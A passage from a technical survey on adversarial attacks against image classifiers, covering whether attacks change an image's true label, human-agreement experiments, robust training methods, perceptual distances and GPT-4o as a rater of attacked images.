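*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reports the closest later observation. Fort attacked a classifier that combines predictions from many layers of one network, using images from CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of the dataset. At a lecture, he showed the audience two of the attacked images, originally of a house and the sea, with a short list of classes. Most people called the house a road and the sea a mountain, as the classifier did. Both changes were within 8/255.

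This confirms that attacks within the usual budget can change what people see, but two chosen examples can't show how often. People also agree more easily when they choose from a short list of answers. Fort writes that such cases were "not infrequent" but gives no count.

Fort's note also shows why someone should look at attacked images. Other researchers had reported that their attack reduced the accuracy of this kind of defence to almost zero. Their program started each round from the previous round's altered image, so the changes could add up to 160/255 over 20 rounds. With the budget applied correctly, Fort measured a preliminary accuracy above 20% for a stronger version of the defence.

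People can also still recognize an image's original class after a strong attack. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people classified ImageNet photographs from ten very different classes, each overlaid with a geometric mask. They averaged more than 93% accuracy at every difficulty level, with 25 photographs per level. This result is not surprising, because a mask hides parts of an object without adding another object.

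RobustBench, the main leaderboard, does not correct for changed labels. In a copy from April 2026, it still ranks the network of Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10, with 73.71% accuracy under attack. Second is MeanSparse, a modified version of the same network that suppresses small variations in its internal signals. Bunzel's survey lists MeanSparse at 75.28%, but an attack adapted to the modification lowers its accuracy to 73.10%. The best model published in 2023 has 71.07%.

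The corrections for invalid images are about 3 to 6 points, at least as large as the gap between the best models of 2023 and 2024. They would change the ranking only if the share of invalid images differs between models. This is plausible because robust models differ in how clearly their gradients show features of other classes.

The highest AutoAttack score for ImageNet in Bunzel's survey is 62.12%, at the standard budget of 4/255. The same model classifies 78.80% of unaltered photographs correctly. It is a MeanSparse version of a large vision transformer, so a better attack might lower its score too. Reznik and colleagues list 62.3% for a model of the same type without MeanSparse, measured on 1,000 photographs. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about three points, so the two results are not clearly different.

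No one knows how many of the ImageNet failures are images that people would relabel. At the standard budget, a change of 4/255 to every value of a 224 by 224 image has an L2 size of about 6.1. This is below the budget at which Gaziv and colleagues first saw more than 10% of people choose the intended animal. Few failures at the standard budget are therefore likely to show a completely different kind of object, but turning one breed of dog into another may take a much smaller change.

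## Whether the model is right when people agree with it

On about 284 of the attacked CIFAR-10 images that the benchmark marked as errors, people and the network gave the same new class. Counting those answers as correct relies on a short argument:

1. An answer is wrong only if it differs from what competent observers say the image shows.
2. On some attacked images, competent observers give the model's new answer.
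3. On those images, the model's new answer is therefore correct.

In this argument, competent observers are people who know the classes, have enough time and are free to say that they can't tell. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) accept the conclusion outright in *Controversial stimuli*. They hold that if people and the attacked model agree on an image's new class, the image is a valid example of that class and the attack has failed.

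*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) defines a misclassification as a mistake relative to the label a human expert would assign, and requires an adversarial example to be misclassified. If an altered image changes the model's answer without causing a mistake, it is only a counterfactual, a nearby input for which the model gives a different answer. The paper also notes that some inputs have no true label. The model is therefore not necessarily right when an attack fails to produce an error.

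### When the label belongs to the object

An altered road sign casts doubt on the premise about observers. In tests made public in 2020, researchers at the security firm McAfee stuck black tape across the middle of the 3 on a 35 mph speed limit sign. According to CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*, the camera system in 2016 Teslas read the sign as 85, and the cruise control sped up. Mobileye, which made the camera system, replied that human drivers could also misread the altered sign as 85. It told Gizmodo that it did not consider this an adversarial attack because stickers on signs "can confuse a human eye".

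Mobileye's defence applies the argument above to a product. Its factual claim is open to doubt. The McAfee researchers found, in tests they called "very limited", that the same attack did not work on a 2020 vehicle with the newest Mobileye camera. If that camera still read the sign as 35, the tape had presumably left enough of the 3 for a person to read it too. Gizmodo's reporter thought the defence might hold for stickers that obscured the number, but not necessarily for the other changes.

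But suppose every driver did read 85. The drivers and the camera would be right about the picture, but the limit on that road would still be 35, and a car doing 85 would still be dangerous.

People who score the picture can fairly reply that a classifier receives only pixels. If a genuine 85 sign and a 35 sign altered with tape produce the same photograph, any classifier must be wrong about one of them. Protection then has to come from other information, and Mobileye said that autonomous vehicles would also use data such as crowdsourced maps. Gilmer and colleagues mention pedestrians who wear shirts with road signs printed on them. A classifier that finds a speed limit sign in such a picture is correct, and if a car obeys the shirt, the fault is in how the car was designed to use the label.

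Other researchers score whether the attacker succeeds. Gilmer and colleagues generally assume that an attacker succeeds by causing a labelling error. But they add that if the attacker can reach the goal more easily without one, the usual attack-and-defence game may leave out something important about the system's security. Their example is knocking over a stop sign. A classifier that then reports no stop sign may be labelling the image correctly, but the car still drives through the junction without stopping.

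On this approach, whether people's agreement with the model matters depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who posts a banned picture needs viewers to recognise it, so the attack fails if the picture has changed so much that viewers agree with the filter's "harmless" label. A smuggler who disguises a knife as a hairbrush wants to fool both the scanner and the guard. The correct label is still "knife" because that is what is in the bag, and the guard's agreement with the scanner makes the smuggler more likely to succeed. For malicious software, human perception may not matter at all, since the label depends on what the program does.

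Theoretical papers also disagree about whether to compare a classifier's output on an altered input with the original label or with the altered input's true label. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) acknowledges that the original label is easier to use, because a tester needs no labels for altered inputs, but prefers the true label because otherwise even a classifier that is always right can have a nonzero error rate. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) argues that the choice depends on the problem. Comparing with the original label requires the classifier's output to stay the same under every allowed change. This suits problems with a strong margin, where the classes are far enough apart that no allowed change leads from one to another. The digits 3 and 8 have very little margin, since a strip of tape can turn one into the other.

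For CIFAR-10, it is reasonable to treat the label observers agree on as correct, because the task is to label the picture and no one is affected by which animal was actually photographed. With a road sign or a luggage scanner, a correct label for the picture can still lead to harm. A tester should record that harm separately instead of calling it a classification error.

### Agreement on an image that the attack selected

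The CIFAR-10 labels support the claim that people sometimes give the model's new answer to an attacked image. The evidence that the model sorts images as people do is much weaker. An attack towards "deer" changes the picture until the model answers "deer", so a successful attack guarantees the model's answer, and only people's answers could have been different.

If people also see a deer, the attack must have changed something that people use, but it may have changed other things as well. Suppose that a model adds up two kinds of evidence for "deer", visible antlers and a faint texture that people don't notice, and answers "deer" once the total passes 1. People answer "deer" once the antlers alone pass 1. An attack that raises both equally changes the model's answer once each passes 0.5, and people's answers once each passes 1. People and the model then agree on the final picture, but the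 model would also answer "deer" for a picture with enough texture and no antlers.

In this example, people need a change twice as large as the model does, the same ratio that Gaziv and colleagues measured. Invisible evidence could explain their result, but so could other differences between people and networks.

A model can also agree with people on most ordinary photographs without using the same evidence. Golan and colleagues imagine a network that separates pets from wild animals by the traces a camera leaves in the image. This would work because owners photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. The network's answers would be right as long as that difference in equipment lasted. A less accurate network that relied on the animals' appearance could be closer to human vision.

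### One image as the budget grows

The final picture also doesn't show what happened at smaller changes. Suppose an attack gradually turns a horse into a dog, and a tester collects labels from both people and the model at every size of change up to 8/255.

| Largest change, in steps out of 255 | People | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | "horse" | "horse" | Correct |
| 3 to 5 | "horse" | "dog" | Error |
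| 6 to 7 | No agreement | "dog" | Not scored |
| 8 | "dog" | "dog" | Correct |

The model's answer is the same from 3 steps to 8, but it is wrong at first and becomes correct because the picture changes. A test that uses only the 8-step picture misses the error.

To avoid any error on this path, the model would have to change its answer at 6 or 7 steps, when people disagree about the label, or at 8. If it changed later than people did, its error would be keeping the old answer.

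The definition of error that Diochnos and colleagues recommend already covers this case. It counts a photograph as a failure if *any* allowed change produces a wrong answer. With an oracle that can also return "no label", the error rate is

$$\Pr_{x}\big[\, \exists\, x' : \|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon,\ \ \mathcal{O}(x') \neq \bot,\ \ f(x') \neq \mathcal{O}(x') \,\big]$$

This rate can only stay the same or rise as $\varepsilon$ grows, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. A score based only on the final pictures can instead improve. With a large enough budget, an attack might turn every horse into a perfect dog, and a model that had failed at half that budget would then score 100%. Gilmer and colleagues call it hardness inversion when a defence scores better against a strictly more powerful attacker. They treat it as a sign of an incomplete evaluation, since the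 stronger attacker could always copy the weaker one.

The choice of attack matters for the same reason. With the same model and photograph, an attack that stops as soon as the model changes its answer would end at 3 steps and expose the error, while one that uses the whole budget would continue to 8 and hide it.

A tester can check a relabelled image by blending increasing proportions of it into the original, with every blend staying within the budget. The tester then shows people the first blend on which the model changes its answer. If they still give the original label, the model has made an ordinary error.

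The existing data suggest that this would happen often, but they don't follow individual images. Gaziv and colleagues made separate attacks at fourteen budgets and compared average rates. Each image needed answers from only two people, too few to find the budget at which it changed class. Whether the model or people change their answer first could differ from one photograph to another. For some photographs, people may never agree with the model, and Gaziv and colleagues leave open how often robust models detect changes of category that people don't see.

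### Images on which two models disagree

Golan and colleagues proposed a test in which a model can't gain agreement with people just by being the target. They search for a controversial stimulus, an image that two models confidently classify differently. At least one model must be wrong whatever the true label is, so the search doesn't require knowing that label. People see the image only after the search, and their answers decide between the models.

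For a model A that should see class $a$ and a model B that should see class $b$, the search raises the score

$$c = \min\big\{\, p_A(a),\ \ 1-p_A(b),\ \ p_B(b),\ \ 1-p_B(a) \,\big\}$$

Each $p$ is the probability a model assigns to one class being present, and a model's probabilities need not add up to one. Suppose A gives 0.95 to "7" and 0.02 to "3", while B gives 0.90 to "3" and 0.30 to "7". The score is the smallest of 0.95, 1 − 0.02, 0.90 and 1 − 0.30, which is 0.70. That is below the 0.75 that Golan and colleagues required, because B assigns too high a probability to "7".

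Each search started from random noise. The study compared nine MNIST models and seven CIFAR-10 models. Thirty people judged 720 of the controversial digits, and two groups of thirty each judged 420 small colour images. Participants rated how likely each class was to be present, so they could accept several classes or none.

When both models were trained ordinarily, the images usually looked meaningless to people, so both models were wrong. When one of the MNIST models was adversarially trained with an L2 budget, traces of digits appeared, and people tended to agree with that model. The classes that adversarially trained models assigned were easier to recognize in the images on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

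On MNIST, the best overall predictor of people's judgements was a generative model rather than a robust one. A generative model learns what images of each digit look like and picks the digit that best explains the picture. On CIFAR-10, the best overall predictor was a hybrid of a generative model and an ordinary classifier, followed by the two adversarially trained networks. On the controversial CIFAR-10 images alone, the difference between the hybrid and the robust networks was not significant. No model predicted a person's judgements as well as other people's average judgements did.

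When two models disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and both may be. Kriegeskorte says that "we usually find that all our current models are wrong" in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, an interview about a review published in August 2026.

### Four robust ImageNet models against 60 people

Classifiers learn to tell objects apart, not to recognise when there is no object, so how they label an image that looks like nothing is weak evidence about their categories. Reznik and colleagues therefore made their 1,008 controversial images with BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet photographs. Their four networks were all adversarially trained with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. Two were convolutional (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two were transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L).

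For each pair of networks, the researchers chose two of eight classes and assigned one to each network. An evolutionary search then adjusted the generator's inputs, trying 22 candidate pictures in each round and building on those that worked. It stopped when both networks gave their assigned class a high probability, or after 500 rounds. The researchers kept three pictures for each combination of the six network pairs and 56 possible class assignments. Ten people chose between the two assigned classes for each picture and marked their choice as certain, hesitating or guessing.

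| Source of the prediction | Pictures | Match with a person's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four networks | Made to target that network | 48.6–51.3% |
| Majority of the other nine people | The same pictures | 85.0–86.8% |
| Each of the four networks | Made to target two of the others | 64.6–72.0% |
| Seventeen further robust networks | All 1,008 | 60.7–73.2%, average 67.3% |
| One other person | All 1,008 | 81.3% on average |

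The targeted networks' figures stayed low even when people agreed or were certain, so ambiguous pictures don't explain them. When all ten people agreed, these networks matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When people were certain of their answers, the networks matched them 48.0% to 52.6% of the time, while the majority answer among other people matched them more than 92% of the time. A measure that also accounts for confidence gave the two convolutional networks slightly better results, 0.10 and 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1.

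The design fixes the average of the four networks' scores at 50%, but it doesn't force each score to be as close to 50% as these are. For example, if ResNet-101 had matched people 86% of the time, the other three would have averaged 38%.

Reznik and colleagues confirmed this with a simulation. For each network, they simulated participants who followed its predictions but disagreed with each other about as much as the real participants did. The network matched these simulated participants 85.5% to 87.9% of the time on the pictures that targeted it. A network with human-like categories would therefore have stood out, and none of the four did. In the most uneven pair, real participants agreed with one network 57.9% of the time and with the other 42.1%, which was not significantly different from an even split.

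These results show that agreement on selected images proves little. About half of people's choices matched the targeted network. A researcher who kept only the matching images would see people agree with a robust network on strange, heavily optimised images and might conclude that they share categories, but the remaining images would suggest the opposite.

The seventeen additional networks are better evidence of a general gap between robust networks and people. They agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with people. Much of the mismatch therefore seems specific to each network rather than a single mistake they share.

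Agreement with people had no detectable link to robust accuracy, accuracy on unaltered photographs or network size, but with only seventeen networks, a moderate link could easily have been missed. All seventeen came from the benchmark for L-infinity attacks at 4/255. Gaziv and colleagues found that L2-trained networks were much better at changing what people see, so networks of that type might do better on this test.

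The pictures are also far from any photograph, and robust training constrains a network's answers only near the training images. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the claim that robust networks generally sort images into categories as humans do, but weaker evidence about how they classify CIFAR-10 photographs altered by 8/255.

### Images that a model treats like a photograph

Attacks test whether changes that alter the model's answer also alter people's answers. Model metamers test whether images that are equivalent to the model are also equivalent to people. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers by adjusting random noise until it produced nearly the same activity as a photograph at one stage of a network. Every later stage then responds in nearly the same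 way too, and the network gives the same answer as it does for the photograph. People sorted the metamers into 16 categories.

Adversarial training made the metamers more recognisable, but training with random changes of the same size did not, so the benefit came from the attack rather than from noise alone. People still didn't always recognise the metamers, even though choosing from 16 options makes guessing easier.

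More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. In a separate comparison, two modified versions of the same network were about equally robust, but the one designed to remove fine detail before shrinking the image had much more recognisable metamers. Like the ImageNet experiment, these results suggest that a robustness score is a poor substitute for asking people what they see.

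Feather and colleagues also tested whether other networks could recognise a network's metamers. Where other networks failed, people usually failed too. Other networks recognised a robust network's metamers more easily, which suggests that adversarial training removes some of a network's peculiarities.

A network that fails this test cannot be a full account of human recognition, but passing is only weak evidence that it is one. A program that returned every image unchanged would pass even though it could not recognise anything, because its metamers would be copies of the photographs.

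## Training and testing that allow the label to change

*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a frog and a deer to explain why large training budgets damage accuracy. An attack with a budget of 16/255 might make a CIFAR-10 frog look partly like a deer. Ordinary adversarial training still requires the network to answer "frog", although it also has to answer "deer" for real photographs of deer. In the paper's experiments, doubling the budget of standard adversarial training from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 81.1% to 64.9%, but raised accuracy under a strong gradient attack at 16/255 from 15.8% to 26.7%.

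The conflict over labels is probably only part of the cause. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, trains the network to give an attacked image the same output as the original. Training it with the larger attack budget lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 80.5% to 75.3% and its accuracy under the 16/255 attack from 19.3% to 10.1%. Conflicting labels don't readily explain why training on large attacks would make a network more vulnerable to them, so large attacks evidently also make training harder.

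One remedy is to have people label the attacked training images, which is practical when the same images can be reused throughout training. Rauter and colleagues could do this for 500 handwritten digits because their search for label-changing digits does not use the network. PGD images, however, depend on the network's current weights, which change after every batch. Addepalli and colleagues trained on about 49,000 photographs for 110 rounds, which makes about 5.4 million different attacked images, far too many for people to label.

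### Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training

Ideally, a network would keep its answer when an attack preserves the true label and switch to the new label when the attack changes it. On images that people can't label, any answer would do. Addepalli and colleagues try to approximate this without human labels, in a method they call Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training. For a final budget of 16/255, it works as follows:

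1. The attack budget is 4/255 for the first quarter of the training and then grows steadily to 16/255. Up to 12/255, the method assumes that attacks preserve the label, and trains the network to give each attacked image the same output as the original.
2. Above 12/255, batches alternate between images that are supposed to change their label and images that are supposed to keep it.
3. For the label-changing batches, PGD first runs with a budget of at least 16/255, which gives a change $\hat\delta$. The trainer then cuts this change back to the current budget and trains the network towards a mixture of two of its own outputs, $\alpha\, p(x) + (1-\alpha)\, p(x+\hat\delta)$, where $p$ is the network's list of class probabilities. The weight $\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0.8. (The main text of the paper has it rising, but the supplement gives these values.)
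4. For the label-preserving batches, the attack maximises $L(x+\delta, y) - \lambda\, \text{LPIPS}(x, x+\delta)$. LPIPS is a distance that compares the activity two pictures produce inside a neural network, so the attack pays a penalty for changing what the picture looks like to that network. The weight $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1, and the target is the network's output on the original.

Every batch also includes the ordinary loss on unaltered images, which ties the network's outputs to the correct labels.

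Suppose the network assigns the original frog image a probability of 90% for "frog" and 2% for "deer", and assigns the strongly attacked version 20% for "frog" and 70% for "deer". With $\alpha = 0.8$, the target is 76% "frog" and about 16% "deer". The network therefore learns to give "frog" a lower probability on the attacked image but still to rank it first, even if the image now shows a deer. With this $\alpha$, "frog" remains the most likely class in the target whenever its probability on the original is more than 25 percentage points above that of every other class.

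### Where the gains come from

Addepalli and colleagues compared their method with AWP, the best earlier method on the RobustBench leaderboard among those that used no extra training data. On a large CIFAR-10 network, both reached about 85.3% accuracy on unaltered images. Their method raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 56.2% to 58.0%, and accuracy under two gradient-free attacks at 16/255 from 30.9% to 35.3%. It also did better than AWP on CIFAR-100, on photographs of house numbers and on a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

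These gains don't all come from the parts of the method that deal with changed labels. The table shows the results, in percent, when Addepalli and colleagues removed those parts on a smaller CIFAR-10 network. Square is one of the two gradient-free attacks.

| Version of the method | Unaltered | Gradient attack, 8/255 | Gradient attack, 16/255 | Square, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget, no special treatment of labels | 71.6 | 47.6 | 25.9 | 31.8 |
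| Growing budget only | 77.2 | 50.5 | 24.9 | 32.0 |
| Growing budget and mixed target | 78.5 | 50.6 | 24.1 | 31.4 |
| Growing budget and LPIPS penalty | 79.3 | 50.6 | 23.7 | 31.2 |
| Full method | 80.2 | 51.4 | 22.7 | 31.2 |

The growing budget alone recovers 5.5 points of accuracy on unaltered images. The two label-related parts together add another 3.1 but slightly lower accuracy at 16/255. The loss of 2.2 points under the gradient attack could be an improvement if the network now changes its answer on images that people would also relabel. The loss of 0.8 points under Square is a loss of robustness by Addepalli and colleagues' own standard, because they use Square expecting it to preserve labels. The label-related parts mostly improve accuracy on unaltered images and at small budgets.

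### Contrast and the size of a safe budget

Addepalli and colleagues also propose that the size of the change needed to alter an image's label depends partly on the image's contrast. Suppose a frog and the mud behind it differ in brightness by 20 steps out of 255. With a budget of 8/255, an attack can brighten the darker one and darken the brighter one by 8 steps each, which leaves a difference of 4. With 16/255, it can reverse the difference. If they differ by 100 steps, a difference of at least 68 remains even at 16/255.

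Their example pictures fit this account. At the larger budgets, low-contrast photographs take on features of another class, while high-contrast ones keep their original appearance. Many photographs of house numbers have low contrast, so for that dataset they treat only changes up to 4/255 as imperceptible. Their method's advantage over AWP also grew with contrast, which they take as a sign that the method helps against label-preserving attacks in particular. Confirming that would require human labels, but contrast is easy to compute, so a tester could report results for high-contrast images separately.

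### The network's own answer as a substitute for a label

For the label-changing batches, training uses the network's prediction on the strongly attacked image in place of a human label. Addepalli and colleagues justify this with perceptually aligned gradients, since large attacks on robust models tend to produce images that look like the class the model now predicts. But people agreed with the network's new prediction on only about 11% of the failures at 8/255 that Bartoldson and colleagues examined. Agreement is probably more common at 16/255 and above, but far from certain.

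If the network classifies the image as a deer while people still see a frog, training on the mixed target reinforces an ordinary adversarial error. The weight of 0.2 equally limits this harm and the benefit when people do see a deer.

### Gradient-free attacks at 16/255

Testing has a similar problem, because an attack that follows a robust model's gradient may change the image's true label. For budgets above 8/255, Addepalli and colleagues therefore mainly use Square, which tries random changes and keeps those that help the attack, and RayS, which searches for a nearby misclassified image using only the model's predicted labels. They argue that, because neither attack uses the gradient, the resulting images keep their true labels.

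Using random search instead of a gradient attack makes label changes less likely but doesn't rule them out. Random search still keeps changes that raise the loss, and on a robust model these may include features of another class. It is slow, needing 5,000 to 10,000 queries per image, and it can miss errors that a gradient attack would find.

The results suggest that this second problem is serious. At 16/255, the full method's accuracy was 31.2% under Square and 22.7% under the gradient attack, a gap of 8.5 points. Most of this gap may exist because Square is a weaker attack, rather than because labels change. At 12/255, where the training method assumes that labels stay the same, accuracy was 43.2% under Square and 36.0% under the gradient attack, a gap of 7.2 points. Robust accuracy measured only with gradient-free attacks is therefore likely to be too high.

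The attack can instead keep the gradient and add the LPIPS penalty, as in the label-preserving batches. Addepalli and colleagues tried this at 16/255 with a range of penalty weights, and their method still outperformed AWP. However, the test is only as reliable as the distance used in the penalty.

### Learned perceptual distances

LPIPS stands for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity. Zhang and colleagues introduced it in 2018, and Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, were the first to use it to train robust classifiers. To compare two pictures, one runs both through an image-recognition network and records the activity in each layer. A layer is a grid of $w_l$ by $h_l$ positions, with a list of numbers at each position. Each list is scaled to length 1, and the whole layer is divided by $\sqrt{w_l h_l}$ so that layers with large grids don't dominate.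 If $\hat a_l(x)$ is the scaled activity in layer $l$, the distance is

$$d(x_1, x_2) = \|\phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2)\|_2, \qquad \phi(x) = \left( \frac{\hat a_1(x)}{\sqrt{w_1 h_1}}, \dots, \frac{\hat a_L(x)}{\sqrt{w_L h_L}} \right)$$

The original version also weights the activations according to human judgements of similarity. Laidlaw and colleagues leave these weights out because the distance works well without them.

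Their perceptual adversarial training is ordinary adversarial training with $d(x, x') \le \varepsilon$ in place of a limit on pixel distance. On ImageNet-100, a subset with every tenth ImageNet class, they tested networks against five attacks: L-infinity, L2, warping, recolouring and changes to the image's JPEG encoding. They counted an image as correctly classified only if the network withstood all five attacks on it. By this measure, accuracy was 0.5% with L-infinity training, 12.3% with L2 training and 32.5% with perceptual training, although perceptual training had used none of the five attacks. On unaltered images, perceptual training gave 72.6% accuracy, compared with 81.7% for L-infinity training and 75.3% for L2 training.

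To check LPIPS distance against human vision, Laidlaw and colleagues collected about 14,000 judgements on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants saw a photograph and its attacked version for one second each, in random order with a quarter-second blank between them, and said whether they were the same or different. They called 4.1% of identical pairs different. Across seven types of attack at three strengths, the average LPIPS distance correlated strongly with the share of pairs that people called different ($r = 0.94$ when computed with AlexNet, a small network trained in the ordinary way).

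Participants in the study judged whether the pictures looked different, not whether their class had changed. Their answers still help explain why the perceptually trained network was only 2.4% accurate under the strongest perceptual attack, which had an LPIPS limit of 0.5. At that limit, people called just 27% of the attacked pictures different from their originals. A picture that looks the same as the original still has the original's label, so most of the network's failures must be ordinary errors.

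### What such a distance can guarantee

A small perceptual distance makes a label change unlikely, but a large one leaves the label uncertain, since people can notice an edit and still see the same class. A limit strict enough to exclude all visible changes also excludes many harmless ones, and a looser limit allows some label changes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance that perfectly separates edits that change the label from those that don't is as hard to build as a perfect classifier, so no limit is likely to solve this problem completely.

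Even for visibility, the correlation of 0.94 makes LPIPS look more precise than it is, because it was calculated from averages over many images. With the same LPIPS limit of 0.5, people noticed the changes in 9% of the pictures from one perceptual attack and 27% of those from another. Fazlija and colleagues compared fifteen automatic measures with people's ratings of individual attacked images. Even the best measure's rank correlation with the ratings was rarely above 0.3, and it was close to zero for three of the six attacks.

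The distance can also miss a change that people see, depending on the network used to compute it. Addepalli and colleagues report that LPIPS based on an adversarially trained network can separate label-changing from label-preserving attacks, while LPIPS based on an ordinary AlexNet can't. This need not contradict the human study, because a distance can track how visible a change is without tracking whether it alters the class. But the evidence is somewhat circular. They assumed that attacks on an adversarially trained network change labels and attacks on an ordinary one preserve them, then measured the distance with an adversarially trained network. An attack that changes a network's output has to change its activity, so a network of the same kind would probably register a large distance whether or not people saw a new class.

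They also give a proof that some value of $\lambda$ makes the penalised attack preserve the label. The proof lets $\lambda$ grow without limit, and a large enough penalty discourages the attack from changing the picture at all. It doesn't show that the attack preserves the label when $\lambda = 1$, the value they used.

### A robust error whose correct answer can vary

The methods described so far judge the classifier against the original label and try to avoid images for which that label is no longer correct. Diochnos and colleagues recommend defining error by the correct label for the altered image instead.

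Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, work with probabilities instead of single labels. Let $p_d(y|x)$ be the true probabilities of the classes for image $x$, $p_\theta(y|x)$ the network's, and $B(x)$ the set of allowed images. The KL divergence measures how far one list of probabilities is from another, and it is zero when they match. The usual error and their replacement, called SCORE, are

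$$R_{\text{usual}} = \mathbb{E}_x \max_{x' \in B(x)} \text{KL}\big(p_d(y|x) \,\|\, p_\theta(y|x')\big)$$

$$R_{\text{SCORE}} = \mathbb{E}_x \max_{x' \in B(x)} \text{KL}\big(p_d(y|x') \,\|\, p_\theta(y|x')\big)$$

SCORE differs from the usual formula only in using the true probabilities for the altered image instead of the original's. Suppose the true probabilities are 90% cat and 10% dog for the original image, but 60% cat and 40% dog after the attack. A network that correctly outputs 60% and 40% for the altered image has an error of zero under SCORE and 0.23 under the usual formula.

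Nobody knows the true probabilities for altered images, so Pang and colleagues can't train on SCORE directly. They prove instead that if a true distance $D$ replaces the KL divergence in both formulas, then

$$|R_{\text{usual}} - C| \;\le\; R_{\text{SCORE}} \;\le\; R_{\text{usual}} + C, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_x \max_{x' \in B(x)} D\big(p_d(y|x),\, p_d(y|x')\big)$$

The constant $C$ is the average over images of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. Reducing the usual error helps at first, but once it falls below $C$, reducing it further raises the lower bound on SCORE. In a toy example where $C$ was about 0.12, SCORE started to rise when the usual error reached that value. The bounds are most useful when $C$ is small and become less useful as labels change more. For example, if $C$ and the usual error are both 0.5, SCORE could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

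In practice, SCORE replaces the KL divergence in ordinary adversarial training with a squared difference. For TRADES on CIFAR-10, this change and a cap on the loss raised accuracy from 81.5% to 83.8% on unaltered images and from 49.1% to 49.6% under AutoAttack. Training still uses the original labels. Pang and colleagues also assume that the most likely class stays the same for all changes within the budget, so they leave the usual test unchanged. SCORE therefore lets a network become less certain near a class boundary, but as they apply it, it doesn't account for images that have crossed one.

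### A different budget for every image

Chowdhury and Urner (2022), in *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that the budget should depend on the image. An earlier version, *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021), gives a definition for two classes. Let $h^*$ be the most accurate possible classifier, and let $\mathcal{B}^h(x)$ be the largest ball around $x$ in which a classifier $h$ never changes its answer. The adaptive robust loss is

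$$\ell(h, x, y) = \mathbf{1}\big[\, h(x) \ne y \ \text{ or }\ \mathcal{B}^{h^*}(x) \not\subseteq \mathcal{B}^{h}(x) \,\big]$$

The classifier fails on $x$ if it gets $x$ wrong, or if its answer changes anywhere in the ball around $x$ where the best classifier's answer stays the same. If the nearest image with another label is at distance 3 from one photograph and 10 from another, the classifier's answer has to stay the same up to distance 3 for the first and 10 for the second. The definition never requires a wrong answer on an image whose label has changed. It still allows errors on images outside the ball that have the same label as $x$.

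The best classifier is unknown, so Chowdhury and Urner estimate the radius from the training data. They take the distance $\rho$ from each example to the nearest example with a different label, and require the classifier to give the same answer everywhere within $c\rho$ of the example. If $c$ is at most one half, the balls of radius $c\rho$ around examples with different labels can't overlap. They prove that training on random points from these balls does not harm a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest example, provided that every input has a definite label and there is enough data. For inputs with $d$ numbers, the theorem requires at least $3^d$ examples, or about $10^{1466}$ for CIFAR-10, so it has no practical use for images. Their experiments used small artificial datasets.

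The estimated radius is also likely to be too large for photographs. Suppose that the nearest ImageNet photograph of another class is at an L2 distance of 80. The estimated radius would be half of that, 40, yet Gaziv and colleagues often made people see a different animal with a change of 30. The estimate is too large because the dataset doesn't include every image that people would put in another class. Setting individual budgets safely would require people to label attacked images, or at least a sample from which to predict the remaining labels.

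### Asking people

Human labels are also the most direct remedy in testing, provided that the sample includes both successful attacks and images on which the model kept its answer. A "none of these" button keeps guesses about unrecognisable images from counting as labels, but people who don't want to look closely can also press it to avoid the effort. Showing unaltered photographs in the same session reveals how often people press it without good reason.

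Fazlija and colleagues show how much the choice of participants can matter. They invited only people who had reported normal colour vision and fluent English, but in the first of their six studies, 17 of 128 people failed a colour-vision test, 16 failed a comprehension check for the task and 5 failed attention checks hidden among the images. Some of the colour-vision failures were probably due to carelessness, but careless answers would also make attacked images look less recognisable than they are.

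They also used an equivalence test, which suits claims that an attack left labels unchanged. The researcher first chooses a tolerance, such as a drop of 2 percentage points in how often people give the original label, and then shows that the true drop is very likely smaller. Researchers often just compare attacked and unaltered images, find no significant difference and conclude that the attack changed nothing, but a small study can get that result simply because it has too few answers.

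Reporting results at several budgets takes no human time if the labels stay the same, and it shows how quickly a model fails. But accuracy can fall as the budget grows either because the model makes more errors or because the attack changes more labels, so the tester needs human labels at several of the budgets.

### Multimodal models as raters

Fazlija and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts text and images, could replace human raters. They gave it instructions based on those for the participants and had it rate each image separately on the same scale from −2 to +2. In the last column, a rating counts as correct if it is positive for an unaltered image or negative for an attacked one.

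| Images | People's mean rating | GPT-4o's mean rating | GPT-4o correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.59 to 1.03 | 1.81 | 95.8% |
| SemanticAdv | −1.06 | −0.91 | 89.1% |
| cAdv | −1.67 | −1.41 | 90.2% |
| NCF | −1.69 | −1.50 | 94.7% |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | −1.51 | 88.7% |
| ACA | −1.16 | −0.63 | 61.4% |
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 0.50 | 29.5% |

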